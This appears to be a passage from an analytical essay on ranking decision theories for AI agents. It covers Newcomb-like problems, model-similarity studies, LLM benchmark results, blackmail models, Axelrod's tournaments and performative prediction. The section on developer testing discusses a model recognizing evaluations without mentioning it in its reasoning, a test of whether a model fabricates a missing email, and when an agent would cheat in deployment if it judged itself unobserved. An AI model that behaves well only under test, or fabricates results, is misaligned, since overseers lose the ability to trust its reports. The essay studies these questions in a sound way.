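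Schwarz's remark that such situations practically never arise was only about Newcomb's problem, not about cases like blackmail, so it doesn't contradict this. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he even allows that purely selfish people in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. Briggs is more sceptical, and argues in the talk *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that real cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare, and that we can often handle them by changing some other part of the problem's description.

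Soares also concedes that what others know about us often affects our payoffs too little to matter, and that people usually cope well because they value honor, fairness and being nice. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. Soares counts every case in which others act on leaked information, while Briggs counts only cases in which the theories give different advice. Briggs's count suits a ranking better, because problems on which every theory earns the same can't change the order. But all three argue from examples or general considerations, and none measures how often such cases occur.

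Remedies proposed for people may work less well for AI agents. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others, but someone who sends an agent to negotiate the price of a car doesn't want it to care about the dealer's profits. Two such agents could have the purely selfish aims that people seldom have, and so face something close to a twin prisoner's dilemma.

### Why AI agents might meet more of them

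Successful software usually runs in many copies. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, expected this to make Newcomb-like problems practically important in the longer term, once copies began interacting in ways that programmers had not scripted. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) write in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that AI agents now meet one another in consumer markets, automated bidding, finance and traffic. They say that the agents in an interaction commonly run on the same family of models, partly because users choose from the few most capable ones, but not how common this is. They consider it rare for an agent to meet an exact copy, which would need the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions.

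An exact copy may not be necessary. Kundu and colleagues write *b* for the chance that, if one agent changes its choice, the other will change in the same way. In the twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two agents who cooperate get $1,000,000 each. An agent that considers defecting, and takes *b* into account, expects

*b* × $1,000 + (1 − *b*) × $1,001,000

which is less than $1,000,000 once *b* is above 0.1%. In the version that Kundu and colleagues used, where cooperation is worth less compared with the temptation to defect, *b* must be above 50%. A CDT agent that regards the similarity as a mere correlation defects at any value of *b*. So the theories can come apart even for loosely similar agents, provided that enough depends on cooperation.

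Researchers have measured how similar models' answers are, but not *b*. Kundu and colleagues gave five models the same questions on morality, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge, and compared their responses. The similarity scores ranged from 62% to 99%, except on a very difficult exam where the models often disagreed. We can't simply use these scores as values of *b*, because two models can agree about moral dilemmas and still bargain differently.

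Someone with an agent's code can predict its choices by running it many times and counting how often it makes each one. This works even when the code is too complicated to analyze, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. A counterparty without the code could buy access to the same model and rehearse a negotiation against it, though the rehearsal would be less accurate if the other agent had private instructions. An agent's reputation can also be enough to predict its behavior. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying self-driving cars because they know the cars are cautious.

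Developers run their models to predict how they will behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, describes many such tests. In one, Anthropic gives the model a computer task that has become impossible, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist, to see whether it will report the problem or invent the email. These tests are good evidence that developers routinely predict their models' behavior, but they don't show how often counterparties do the same.

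If a developer tests models in situations that resemble deployment and releases only those that behave well, how a model would behave in deployment affects whether it is deployed. This resembles the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full rarely sees them full.

However, CDT often recommends the same action as its rivals here. Suppose an agent assigns probability *t* to being in a test. Cheating gains it 1 in real use and loses it 100 in a test, because the developer will then withhold the model. A CDT agent that cares about this loss does not cheat whenever 100*t* > 1 − *t*, that is, when *t* is above 1/101. The theories disagree only when the agent is almost certain that it is not in a test.

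It therefore matters how often agents can tell that they are being tested, and developers have begun to measure this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 recognizes evaluations at a significant rate and doesn't always mention this in its written reasoning. Measurements can disagree, though. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that an earlier Claude model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors did, but that a second set of data suggested the opposite. Recognizing tests also weakens the comparison with Newcomb's problem, because a model's behavior in tests then predicts its behavior elsewhere less well.

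Personal agents that send email and make purchases for their users are in mass use by late 2026, so many agents could soon be bargaining with one another. But the number of users would be a poor guide to how often the decision theories disagree. An agent may face a Newcomb-like choice when it haggles with a seller's agent running on the same model, but buying a pair of shoes at the listed price is an ordinary choice. The companies that run these agents could count both kinds of transaction.

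All four features therefore have some basis in how people build and use AI systems. But none of this evidence shows what share of an agent's decisions these features affect, and the claim that AI agents often face Newcomb-like problems remains a conjecture.

### How current systems choose

To apply V(T) to an existing system, we also need to know which theory T describes its choices. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for testing models on Newcomb-like problems. Some test understanding, for example by asking what CDT would recommend. Others ask what the model itself would do. Models that understood the theories better tended to favor EDT over CDT. Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models. It also found that both understanding and agreement with EDT increased when a model used more computation to answer.

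EDT and FDT agree on most of these questions, so Anthropic also looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose their shared answer 10 times. Anthropic suggests that its models may be moving towards FDT rather than EDT.

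In one of the transcripts, a perfect predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million. The letter arrives only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal, which costs $150 million, and the agent will refuse. EDT recommends paying because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, while CDT and FDT recommend refusing because paying cannot prevent one. The model refused, but it also recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled their answer, and wrote that this was the expected one. Its choice might therefore reflect what it had read more than how it would act in an unfamiliar situation.

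Emery Cooper examined the answers of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, and they fit FDT less well. The model did not fully agree with EDT on 17 questions, excluding those with confounding features. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of these, so FDT can't explain the model's disagreement with EDT there. One of the 13 resembles the smoking lesion, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence would recommend smoking.

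Informal tests give a similar mixture. The LessWrong post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that seven leading models of early 2026 all one-boxed in Newcomb's problem. Six of them also chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and the seventh declined to answer. By contrast, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists preferred two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21% preferred one.

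The post then reduces the million dollars to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers now average 0.99 × $1,001 = $991 and two-boxers average 0.01 × $1,001 + $1,000 = $1,010, so EDT and FDT both recommend taking two boxes. Two models switched to two-boxing. Another did the calculation correctly but still took one box. Others may have assumed a perfect predictor, in which case one-boxing still earns a dollar more. Each model answered only a few questions, so this is weak evidence about any particular model, but it shows that one-boxing alone doesn't identify the theory behind the choice.

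Kundu and colleagues tested choices more directly by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples for each decision. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the models defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation beginning somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to defecting at higher levels.

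The models' written reasoning mostly cited their own payoffs rather than the total for both players, which fits EDT or FDT better than a CDT agent that cares about the other player. However, two of the five models in a follow-up test also cooperated when the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Agreement between random numbers is no evidence about what another player will do, so neither EDT nor FDT recommends cooperating in that case.

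These studies measure attitudes, not how often the problems arise. According to Epoch AI, the DTBench benchmark has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, all written by hand to test reasoning about Newcomb-like problems. A model that agrees with EDT on 80% of the attitude questions might go months without facing a choice on which EDT and CDT differ.

### What training rewards

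Training can push a system towards one theory without anyone intending it. Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that have earned the most reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the agent is to choose each option, but not which one it will pick this time. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the average reward is 10*p* for one-boxing and 10*p* + 5 for two-boxing.

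| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For any given prediction, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, so an agent that keeps trying both will learn to prefer two-boxing. As it does, its average reward falls from 10 to 5. Bell and colleagues study learners like this, which estimate the value of each action and keep exploring. They prove that such learners can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that the agent has that policy. Always one-boxing fails this condition. In Death in Damascus, some of these learners never settle.

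The learner's behavior in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor responds to. If the predictor forecasts each actual choice with a fixed accuracy, the learner finds that one-boxing is usually followed by more money, and learns to one-box. The same training method can therefore produce behavior that looks like CDT in one environment and EDT in another. The proofs cover a particular family of learning methods, so they don't show how training affects today's language models.

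Another complication is that someone has to assign the rewards. Oesterheld considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each choice by how much good she expects it to do. The agent needs a decision theory to choose the act with the best expected score, and the overseer may need one to estimate what the act achieved. Which of the two theories determines the agent's behavior depends on what the overseer can see.

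Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 90% accurate. If the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent received, she can base the agent's score on that amount, and her own decision theory makes no difference. A CDT agent will two-box and an EDT agent will one-box, as usual.

Now suppose the money goes into an investment that the overseer can't observe, so she can estimate the payoff only from the agent's choice. An overseer who uses EDT gives one-boxing a score of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxing a score of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. A CDT agent now one-boxes, because its choice causes the higher score. An overseer who uses CDT scores two-boxing $1,000 above one-boxing, and then even an EDT agent two-boxes.

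In practice an overseer may score an agent partly on results and partly on the choice itself, and Oesterheld concludes that both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's then need attention. A developer who wants the overseer's theory to determine the agent's choices can have her assign scores before she sees any results, but the scores will be less accurate. His model covers a single decision by an agent that already understands how the overseer scores it. Even in this simple case, knowing the agent's own decision theory isn't enough to predict its choices.

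### What a usable estimate needs

A company that wants to estimate *q*, the fraction of its agents' decisions that are Newcomb-like, first needs a sampling frame, meaning a list of decisions to sample from. Logs of completed transactions omit whatever never happened because someone predicted the agent's response. For example, an agent that refuses to pay blackmailers may have no record of blackmail because it deterred them, which is the benefit FDT's defenders claim for the theory. The company would also have to decide whether to include decisions made during tests, since these may be many of a model's choices.

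If ordinary choices resembled the medical cases used earlier, the company would only need to know whether *q* was above about 0.1%. Finding no Newcomb-like case in a random sample of 3,000 decisions would give 95% confidence that it was not. But that threshold depends on the stakes. If one decision in 100,000 is Newcomb-like and the right theory earns $1,000,000 more on it, that advantage averages $10 per decision. A random sample of 3,000 would contain no such case about 97% of the time. The company should therefore sample high-stakes decisions more heavily and correct for this when it calculates the average.

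The ranking also needs a way to find out how well each theory would have performed. Bell and colleagues show how an ordinary experiment can mislead. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving may perform better because it prevents accidents. If the company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers will learn this and start cutting them off, which will lengthen journeys and remove some of the safety benefit.

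The daily experiment holds other people's expectations fixed, as act-level scoring does. To get a theory-level score, the company would have to assign one policy to all its cars in some towns and another policy to all its cars in other towns, then wait for drivers to notice. This is slower and more expensive, and it produces far fewer independent results.

Simulation is an alternative that takes fewer resources. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose running agents through many environments that can simulate them and respond to what they would do. The environments in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence cannot do this. But whoever assembles the environments also chooses how much each kind counts, so the results still need weights from another source.

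Finally, the estimate has to allow for change, since one that was accurate in spring could be out of date by autumn. If agents meet at random and the share running on a certain model rises from 10% to 40%, an agent on that model will meet another one in 40% of its encounters instead of 10%. A new model may also recognize tests more often than the old one, and counterparties may adapt to the theory the agents follow.

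### Does past success tell us which theory to use?

Suppose the company solves all these problems and finds that agents following EDT earned the most last year. In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Clifton and DiGiovanni develop the argument, mentioned earlier, that good performance gives little guidance by itself. We ultimately want future success, and past success is evidence of it only to the extent that we expect whatever produced it to continue. For example, we may trust our instincts about people's characters but not about share prices, because we have some idea why instinct works in one case and not the other.

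We then need a reason for our beliefs about what will continue. We could say that our way of forming such beliefs has worked well so far, but that also appeals to past success, which raises the same question. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the justification must end in principles that we accept for some reason other than their performance. Their examples include Occam's razor and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favor any of them.

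Suppose the company's record shows that *q* has been 0.5% every month. That record fits two hypotheses equally well: that *q* will stay at 0.5%, and that it will stay there until the next major model comes out and then rise to 5%. Someone who favors simple hypotheses may prefer the first, while someone who thinks new models usually change how agents bargain may prefer the second. Defending the first on the grounds that simple hypotheses have done well in the past would assume the principle in question.

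Some methods that try various strategies and keep using whichever have done best are mathematically guaranteed, given enough data, to approach the best performance any of those strategies could achieve. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that this requires many attempts, observable results, and recoverable mistakes. An agent that buys groceries roughly meets these conditions, but as AI safety researchers they are mainly concerned with agents whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe, which do not.

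One reader of the essay objected that they knew of nobody who thinks avoiding dominated strategies (those certain to do worse than some alternative) is enough to tell us what to do. The authors replied that people often appeal to "winning" in conversation and in comments without noticing how much they are assuming. Another reader thought "winning" is vague enough to include fitting the evidence and taking advice, so no further principles are needed. The authors replied that this vagueness is the problem, because each precise meaning they examined either leaves too much undecided or replaces our real goals with something else.

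A third reader defended the idea of winning in Newcomb's problem, arguing that an agent's choice can determine whether a situation ever arises, and that thinking about winning reminds us to ask which situations are real. This describes well what theory-level scoring adds, but a causal decision theorist would deny that the agent's present choice can determine whether the situation arises. They would still disagree after a year of accurate logs, because both sides can accept every payment recorded.

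A commenter who had discussed the essay with its authors gave a more promising reply. He or she took the essay to be about what ultimately justifies standards of rationality, not about which rules work best for ordinary agents in common environments once a standard is accepted. If so, a company can still compare decision theories empirically, as long as the people involved agree on how to score them and how far to extrapolate. The regress also applies to testing medicines or bridges, and few people conclude that those tests are useless. It causes more trouble when the important cases are rare or new, because people who agree about the data may then disagree about what to expect.

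The discussion also covered cases where we can't assign even rough probabilities. One commenter argued that someone with no idea whether a project is good should still prefer investigating it and following the findings over investigating it and then making no recommendation. Similarly, a company with no idea of *q* could prefer measuring it and using the result over measuring it and ignoring the result. One reply was that this doesn't settle whether to investigate at all, because the investigation has side effects and the effort could have gone elsewhere.

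## When other agents change the problems a theory meets

A company that logs its agents' decisions learns how often each kind of problem arises under the theory those agents already follow. If it then switches them to a different theory, other people may respond, and the frequencies may change. V(T), as defined so far, leaves this out because weight(p) is the same for every theory. To include it, we can replace weight(p) with weight(p | T), which is how often problem p arises for agents whom others know or expect to follow T:

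V(T) = Σₚ weight(p | T) × payoff(T, p)

The problem distribution is then endogenous, meaning that it depends on the theory we are trying to evaluate.

### Blackmail with fixed and changing weights

Suppose an agent loses 1 by giving in to a blackmailer, 10 by refusing, and nothing if it is never threatened. If blackmailers threaten half of all agents whatever their policy, agents who would give in lose 0.5 on average and those who would refuse lose 5. If blackmailers instead threaten 90% of agents who would give in and 5% of those who would refuse, the average losses are 0.9 and 0.5.

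No fixed weight could produce the second ranking, because at any given frequency of threats, refusing costs ten times as much as paying. A company whose agents all pay would find threats in 90% of cases and calculate that refusing would cost 9 instead of 0.9. A company whose agents all refuse would find threats in 5% of cases and calculate that paying would cost 0.05 instead of 0.5. Both companies would wrongly conclude that paying is better, even though a policy of refusing costs 0.5 and a policy of paying costs 0.9.

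Refusing does not always do better when the weights change. If blackmailers threaten 90% of payers, refusing is better only if they threaten fewer than 9% of refusers. Suppose they threaten everyone they expect to pay and nobody else, and judge each group correctly with probability *a*. Payers then lose *a* on average and refusers lose 10(1 − *a*), so refusing is better only if *a* is above 10/11, or about 91%, whereas one-boxing in Newcomb's problem needed a predictor who was only 50.05% accurate.

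We could keep the weights fixed by starting the problem earlier, when the blackmailer is still deciding whom to threaten. Every agent would then face the same problem, and the chance of a threat would be part of the payoff, as in Demski's definition of a decision problem. This wouldn't change the totals. It is a mistake, though, to start the problem when the demand arrives and also assume that every theory's followers receive equally many demands.

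### Observation, prediction and popularity

Other people can respond to an agent's theory in at least three ways, which affect the comparison between theories differently.

Other agents may observe how an agent behaves. Bell and colleagues give the example of people who would like to watch a cat video but skip it because they know their recommendations would soon be full of cats. So whether a recommendation succeeds depends partly on what users have learned about the system's policy. When others respond to an agent's record, CDT often gives the same advice as its rivals, because her present act causes their later responses. Suppose a blackmailer considers threatening her once a year. Refusing today leaves her 9 worse off than giving in would, but if it gives her a lasting reputation as a refuser, and she refuses any later threats, she is 0.4 better off each year. A CDT agent who expects this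 benefit to last more than 22 years would refuse.

Others may also predict what she will do without having seen her do anything similar, as the predictor who sends a letter about a possible scandal does. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the rumor is of termites that would cost $1,000,000, and the letter demands $1,000. As before, the predictor sends the letter only to agents who either have no termites and will pay, or have termites and will refuse. EDT agents again pay, while CDT and FDT agents refuse.

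If 1% of such rumors are true, EDT agents receive the letter 99% of the time and pay the predictor an average of $990. CDT and FDT agents receive it 1% of the time and pay nothing. EDT, CDT and FDT agents all have termites equally often. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a competent predictor can reliably take money from someone it knows follows EDT. But in ordinary blackmail, prediction hurts CDT agents as well as EDT agents.

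Finally, a theory may be so common that people adapt to it without knowing anything about the individual they are dealing with. Suppose a blackmailer can't tell payers from refusers, and gains 1 from each payer but loses 1 on each refuser. He threatens everyone if more than half the population pays, and nobody if fewer than half do. When 60% pay, an agent who switches to refusing loses 10 instead of 1 and has almost no effect on the blackmailer. If enough others switch too, the threats stop, and the remaining payers benefit as much as the refusers.

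In this last case, "how well a theory performs" could mean how well one more follower would do in the present population, or how well everyone would do if the theory were widespread. A person choosing a theory for herself probably needs to know the first, while a company choosing one for millions of agents may need something closer to the second.

### Someone who sets out to punish a theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who wants to punish agents for using FDT and so gives them choices between bad and worse options, while giving CDT agents excellent ones. Schwarz says an engineer in such an environment would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

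The usual fairness conditions exclude this case because the punisher responds to the theory itself. But an engineer who wants her agent to do well has no reason to ignore an unfair loss, just as someone choosing a car has no reason to ignore the risk of theft. She should weight the loss by how likely her agent is to meet the punisher. In the blackmail example, refusers do better than payers by 0.4 on average. If 1% of refusers met a punisher and each lost 40 as a result, the advantage would disappear.

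The engineer shouldn't give the punisher much weight just because we can imagine him, since we can equally well imagine someone who punishes CDT agents. She needs evidence that one of them is more common, such as a motive. Blackmailers have an obvious motive to retaliate against agents who refuse to pay, but they would probably retaliate against anyone who refused, including Schwarz's proud CDT agent. They would be penalizing agents for refusing, not for following FDT, and most definitions of fairness allow that.

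The engineer might also try to hide which theory her agent follows. This would protect the agent from the punisher, but it could remove the benefit of refusing, since blackmailers leave refusers alone only if they can recognize them. If hiding the theory meant that blackmailers threatened her agent 20% of the time instead of 5%, its average loss from refusing would rise from 0.5 to 2.

### Axelrod's tournaments

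Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments that resemble the proposed ranking of decision theories. He invited people to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. In each round, both programs got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got 0. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random, and the program with the highest average score won.

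Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's first tournament against 13 other entries. He published the results and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, this time without telling the players how long each match would last, and tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. It won by earning close to 3 points a round with many different opponents. Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it was simple, never defected first, retaliated promptly, forgave, and did not try to beat the other player.

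The other entries also affected how well a program ranked. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code from the second tournament running again and found that its players cooperated 75% of the time on average. Many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, so they wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The first ranking therefore helped shape the field for the second. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of the new programs would have done substantially better than tit-for-tat in the first tournament, but in the second they had to play against one another, and tit-for-tat finished ahead of them.

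Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times to average out chance, and then changed the entrants and the rules. The table also includes a result from *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, in which Glynatsi and Knight (2020) drew random groups of players from a pool of 195 strategies.

| Tournament | How tit-for-tat did |
|---|---|
| The 63 strategies of the second tournament | First in 63% of runs |
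| The same, plus one to four newer strategies | First in 61% to 85% of tournaments, depending on the number added |
| The same 63, with a 1% chance that a move is reversed by accident | Below 10th place |
| All 63, plus 209 newer strategies | Below 16th place |
| Random groups from the pool of 195 | Typically about a third of the way down |

Otto Borufsen's strategy, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat, won 31% of the reruns of the original tournament, although it had come third in Axelrod's single run. It also did better than tit-for-tat when some moves were accidental and when the field was largest. So tit-for-tat's victory was not a fluke, but it depended on having mostly the original opponents and no accidental moves.

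Most of the leaders in the largest field were computer-trained strategies, which Glynatsi and Knight expected to do well because their designers had trained them against the same collection of opponents. None of the top 15 strategies in Glynatsi and Knight's standard tournaments was in the top 15 when moves could go wrong or when matches could end at random after any round. Always defecting came second in the tournaments with random endings, many of which had very short matches. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, conclude that no strategy yet does well across such varied conditions.

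The scoring rule also matters. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) found in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that tit-for-tat's success depended on the criterion for winning and the exact payoffs. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) let successful strategies spread through a population. Some of the strategies they trained evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that lets players recognize their own kind, and these strategies were the best at keeping others from taking over.

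Contestants can even create the environment they are tested in. In a 2004 tournament that Glynatsi and Knight describe, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognize one another and worked together to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top places. Excluding the team would have restored the spirit of the contest, but an agent negotiating in a real market may well meet coordinated opponents.

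A ranking of decision theories would show how each theory performed against a particular set of agents, and publishing it could change that set. If people adopted the top-ranked theory, its followers would meet one another more often, and other agents would have more reason to study how to exploit them.

### The best theory for the problems it produces

Machine learning researchers have a formal model of a similar problem. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will default, the bank may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model θ, and measure the model by its average loss on its own data:

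PR(θ) = E[loss(Z, θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

The model appears in both the loss and the distribution, just as T appears twice in our revised formula. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest PR(θ). It is *performatively stable* if, on the data it produces, no other model would have a lower loss.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.6 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). If a forecaster starts at 60%, the coin lands heads 62% of the time. If she keeps correcting her forecast to match, it approaches 62.5%, which is stable because the coin then lands heads exactly as often as she predicts. But her average squared error is slightly lower if she forecasts 66.7%, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

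The difference is much larger in the blackmail example. Within each column of the table, blackmailers' expectations are fixed, and so is how often they make threats.

| | Blackmailers expect payment (90% threatened) | Blackmailers expect refusal (5% threatened) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −0.9 | −0.05 |
| Refuse | −9 | −0.5 |

Paying does better in both columns, so it is the only stable policy. But if blackmailers can recognize an agent's policy, the agent gets −0.9 if it pays and −0.5 if it refuses, so refusing is optimal. If a developer repeatedly logs the threats her agents receive and switches the agents to whichever policy does best on those threats, the agents will end up paying.

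Comparing policies within a column holds other people's expectations fixed, much as act-level scoring does. It is the right comparison for someone whose policy will not affect the threats she receives. An engineer who chooses a policy that others will learn about should compare −0.9 with −0.5. (Whether paying is rational once a threat has arrived is a separate question.)

Many learning algorithms make only the first comparison. The learners Bell and colleagues studied would come to prefer paying here, just as they come to prefer two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly.

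Some problems have no stable solution. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster picks a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if her forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Whenever she corrects her forecast to match the last outcome, the outcome changes, so her forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably well-behaved loss functions, repeated correction reaches a stable model if the data change little enough when the model changes. Under further conditions, that model is also close to the optimal one. These results don't cover blackmailers who cut their threats from 90% to 5%, because that change is too large.

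Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that a learner that can randomize can find an approximately stable solution however the data respond. It can run any of several common learning algorithms and choose at random among the models the algorithm produces. In the example with no stable forecast, the learner could pick a number just below 1/2 half the time and a number just above it otherwise. Half the outcomes would then be 1 and half 0, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on them. This result is useful to someone who wants to stop retraining a model repeatedly. It helps less with ranking decision theories, because a stable policy can be worse than an unstable one, as paying is here.

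### Racing to commit first

Perdomo and colleagues point out that when people adapt strategically to a model, the optimal model is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best choice for a player who moves first and knows how the others will respond. In the blackmail example, the engineer can benefit from refusing because she chooses a policy and the blackmailers adjust to it. But blackmailers can choose policies too. If they commit to carrying out threats against everyone, whether or not they profit, refusers lose 10 and payers lose 1.

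Each side therefore has a reason to fix its policy before the other does, which leads to a commitment race. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel will win if the other can still swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

The agent who goes first is the one whose policy the other takes as given, whether or not she acts earlier in time. In the number-writing game described earlier, a player can safely write 9 only if her opponent will predict this and settle for 1. An agent who studies her opponent's commitments before making her own may find that her best response is to give in. She therefore has a reason to commit before learning much about her opponent, when she is also more likely to choose badly.

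Updateless agents are especially exposed to this problem, because they use their initial probabilities to choose a policy for every situation. This protects them from many kinds of pressure, but two such agents may choose incompatible policies. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggests that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can be stuck with bad initial beliefs and more often fail to coordinate.

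One possible defense is to make greedy commitments unprofitable. Suppose two agents must divide 10, and one considers an equal split fair. If her opponent demands 6, she can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than 5 on average, so an opponent who can predict her response would do better to ask for 5. She does not have to commit before her opponent, and she still usually accepts demands that are only slightly unfair.

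The defense works less well when the two disagree about fairness. If each thinks a fair division would give her 6, the one who receives a demand for 6 will accept with a probability slightly below 4/6, so both will get nothing about a third of the time. The defense also fails against an opponent who committed to her demand without considering how others would respond.

Commitments can also prevent any policy from staying ranked first. Suppose some members of a population always insist on 8 out of 10, while the rest yield to them and take 2. Two yielders split the 10 equally, and two insisters get nothing. If a fraction *x* insists and people meet at random, insisters average 8(1 − *x*) and yielders average 5 − 3*x*.

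| Share who insist | Insisters' average | Yielders' average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Insisting ranks first when fewer than 60% of people insist, and yielding ranks first when more do. If people gradually copy the leading policy, the population will move towards 60%, where the two policies tie at 3.2. If everyone yielded, each person would get 5, but anyone who alone switched to insisting would get 8. If everyone switches to the leading policy at once, the ranking will reverse each time, like the forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1.

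Bell and colleagues prove that if the environment responds continuously to an agent's policy, at least one policy, possibly a randomized one, takes only actions that are best given that policy. But they construct a problem with three actions in which a common type of learner keeps moving away from the only such policy.

Several policies can also be stable, and some can be better than others. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent plays against an opponent who follows the same policy. Both get 2 if they choose *a*, both get 1 if they choose *b*, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both stable. In a population that always chooses *b*, anyone who tries *a* alone gets nothing. A ranking based on that population's results would therefore put *b* first, even though everyone would earn twice as much if they all chose *a*.

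## Choosing by worst case or regret when the distribution is unknown

Suppose a developer has to choose a decision theory for an agent but has no idea how often the agent will face each kind of problem. She can still list the problems she considers possible and ask how badly each theory might do on them.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it, in terms of losses, in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and suggested a different rule, minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given situation is the gap between its payoff and that of the best option there.

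Here the options are decision theories and the situations are problems. Each payoff is still the average from following a theory in a problem, so the predictor's 99% accuracy still affects it. The developer avoids only having to assign weights to the problems.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that public planners like minimax regret because it gives them a clear procedure without requiring them to assign probabilities, which protects them from suspicions of favoritism. It might appeal to defenders of CDT and EDT for the same reason, since each side has grounds to distrust the other's weights. Listing the same problem ten times also doesn't affect a ranking by minimax regret, though it can change a ranking that gives every listed problem equal weight.

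Giving every agent the same extra amount in one problem can change which theory maximin picks, but not which theory has the smallest maximum regret. In thousands of dollars, EDT agents average 990 in Newcomb's problem and CDT agents average 11. If half of all people have the lesion, EDT agents average 500 in the medical case and CDT agents 501. EDT's lowest average is 500 and CDT's is 11, so maximin picks EDT. If we add the mirror problem, which pays 979 to agents disposed to two-box and nothing to others, EDT's lowest average falls to 0 and maximin picks CDT. But if the predictor in the mirror problem also gives everyone an extra 20, EDT's lowest average rises to 20 and maximin picks EDT again. The extra 20 favors neither theory, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them.

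Anderson and Zachary make the same complaint about cases where every option does badly in a disaster. Maximin may then choose by a tiny difference within the disaster and ignore large differences elsewhere. Regret leaves out whatever everyone receives regardless of choice. The next table gives regrets in thousands of dollars, measured against the better of the two theories.

| | Newcomb's problem | Medical case | Mirror problem | Largest regret without the mirror | Largest regret with the mirror |
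|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0 | 1 | 979 | 1 | 979 |
| CDT | 979 | 0 | 0 | 979 | 979 |
| Coin flip between them | 489.5 | 0.5 | 489.5 | 489.5 | 489.5 |

Minimax regret clearly picks EDT unless the mirror problem is included, in which case the two theories tie. FDT would tie with them, because its followers also one-box and so miss the 979.

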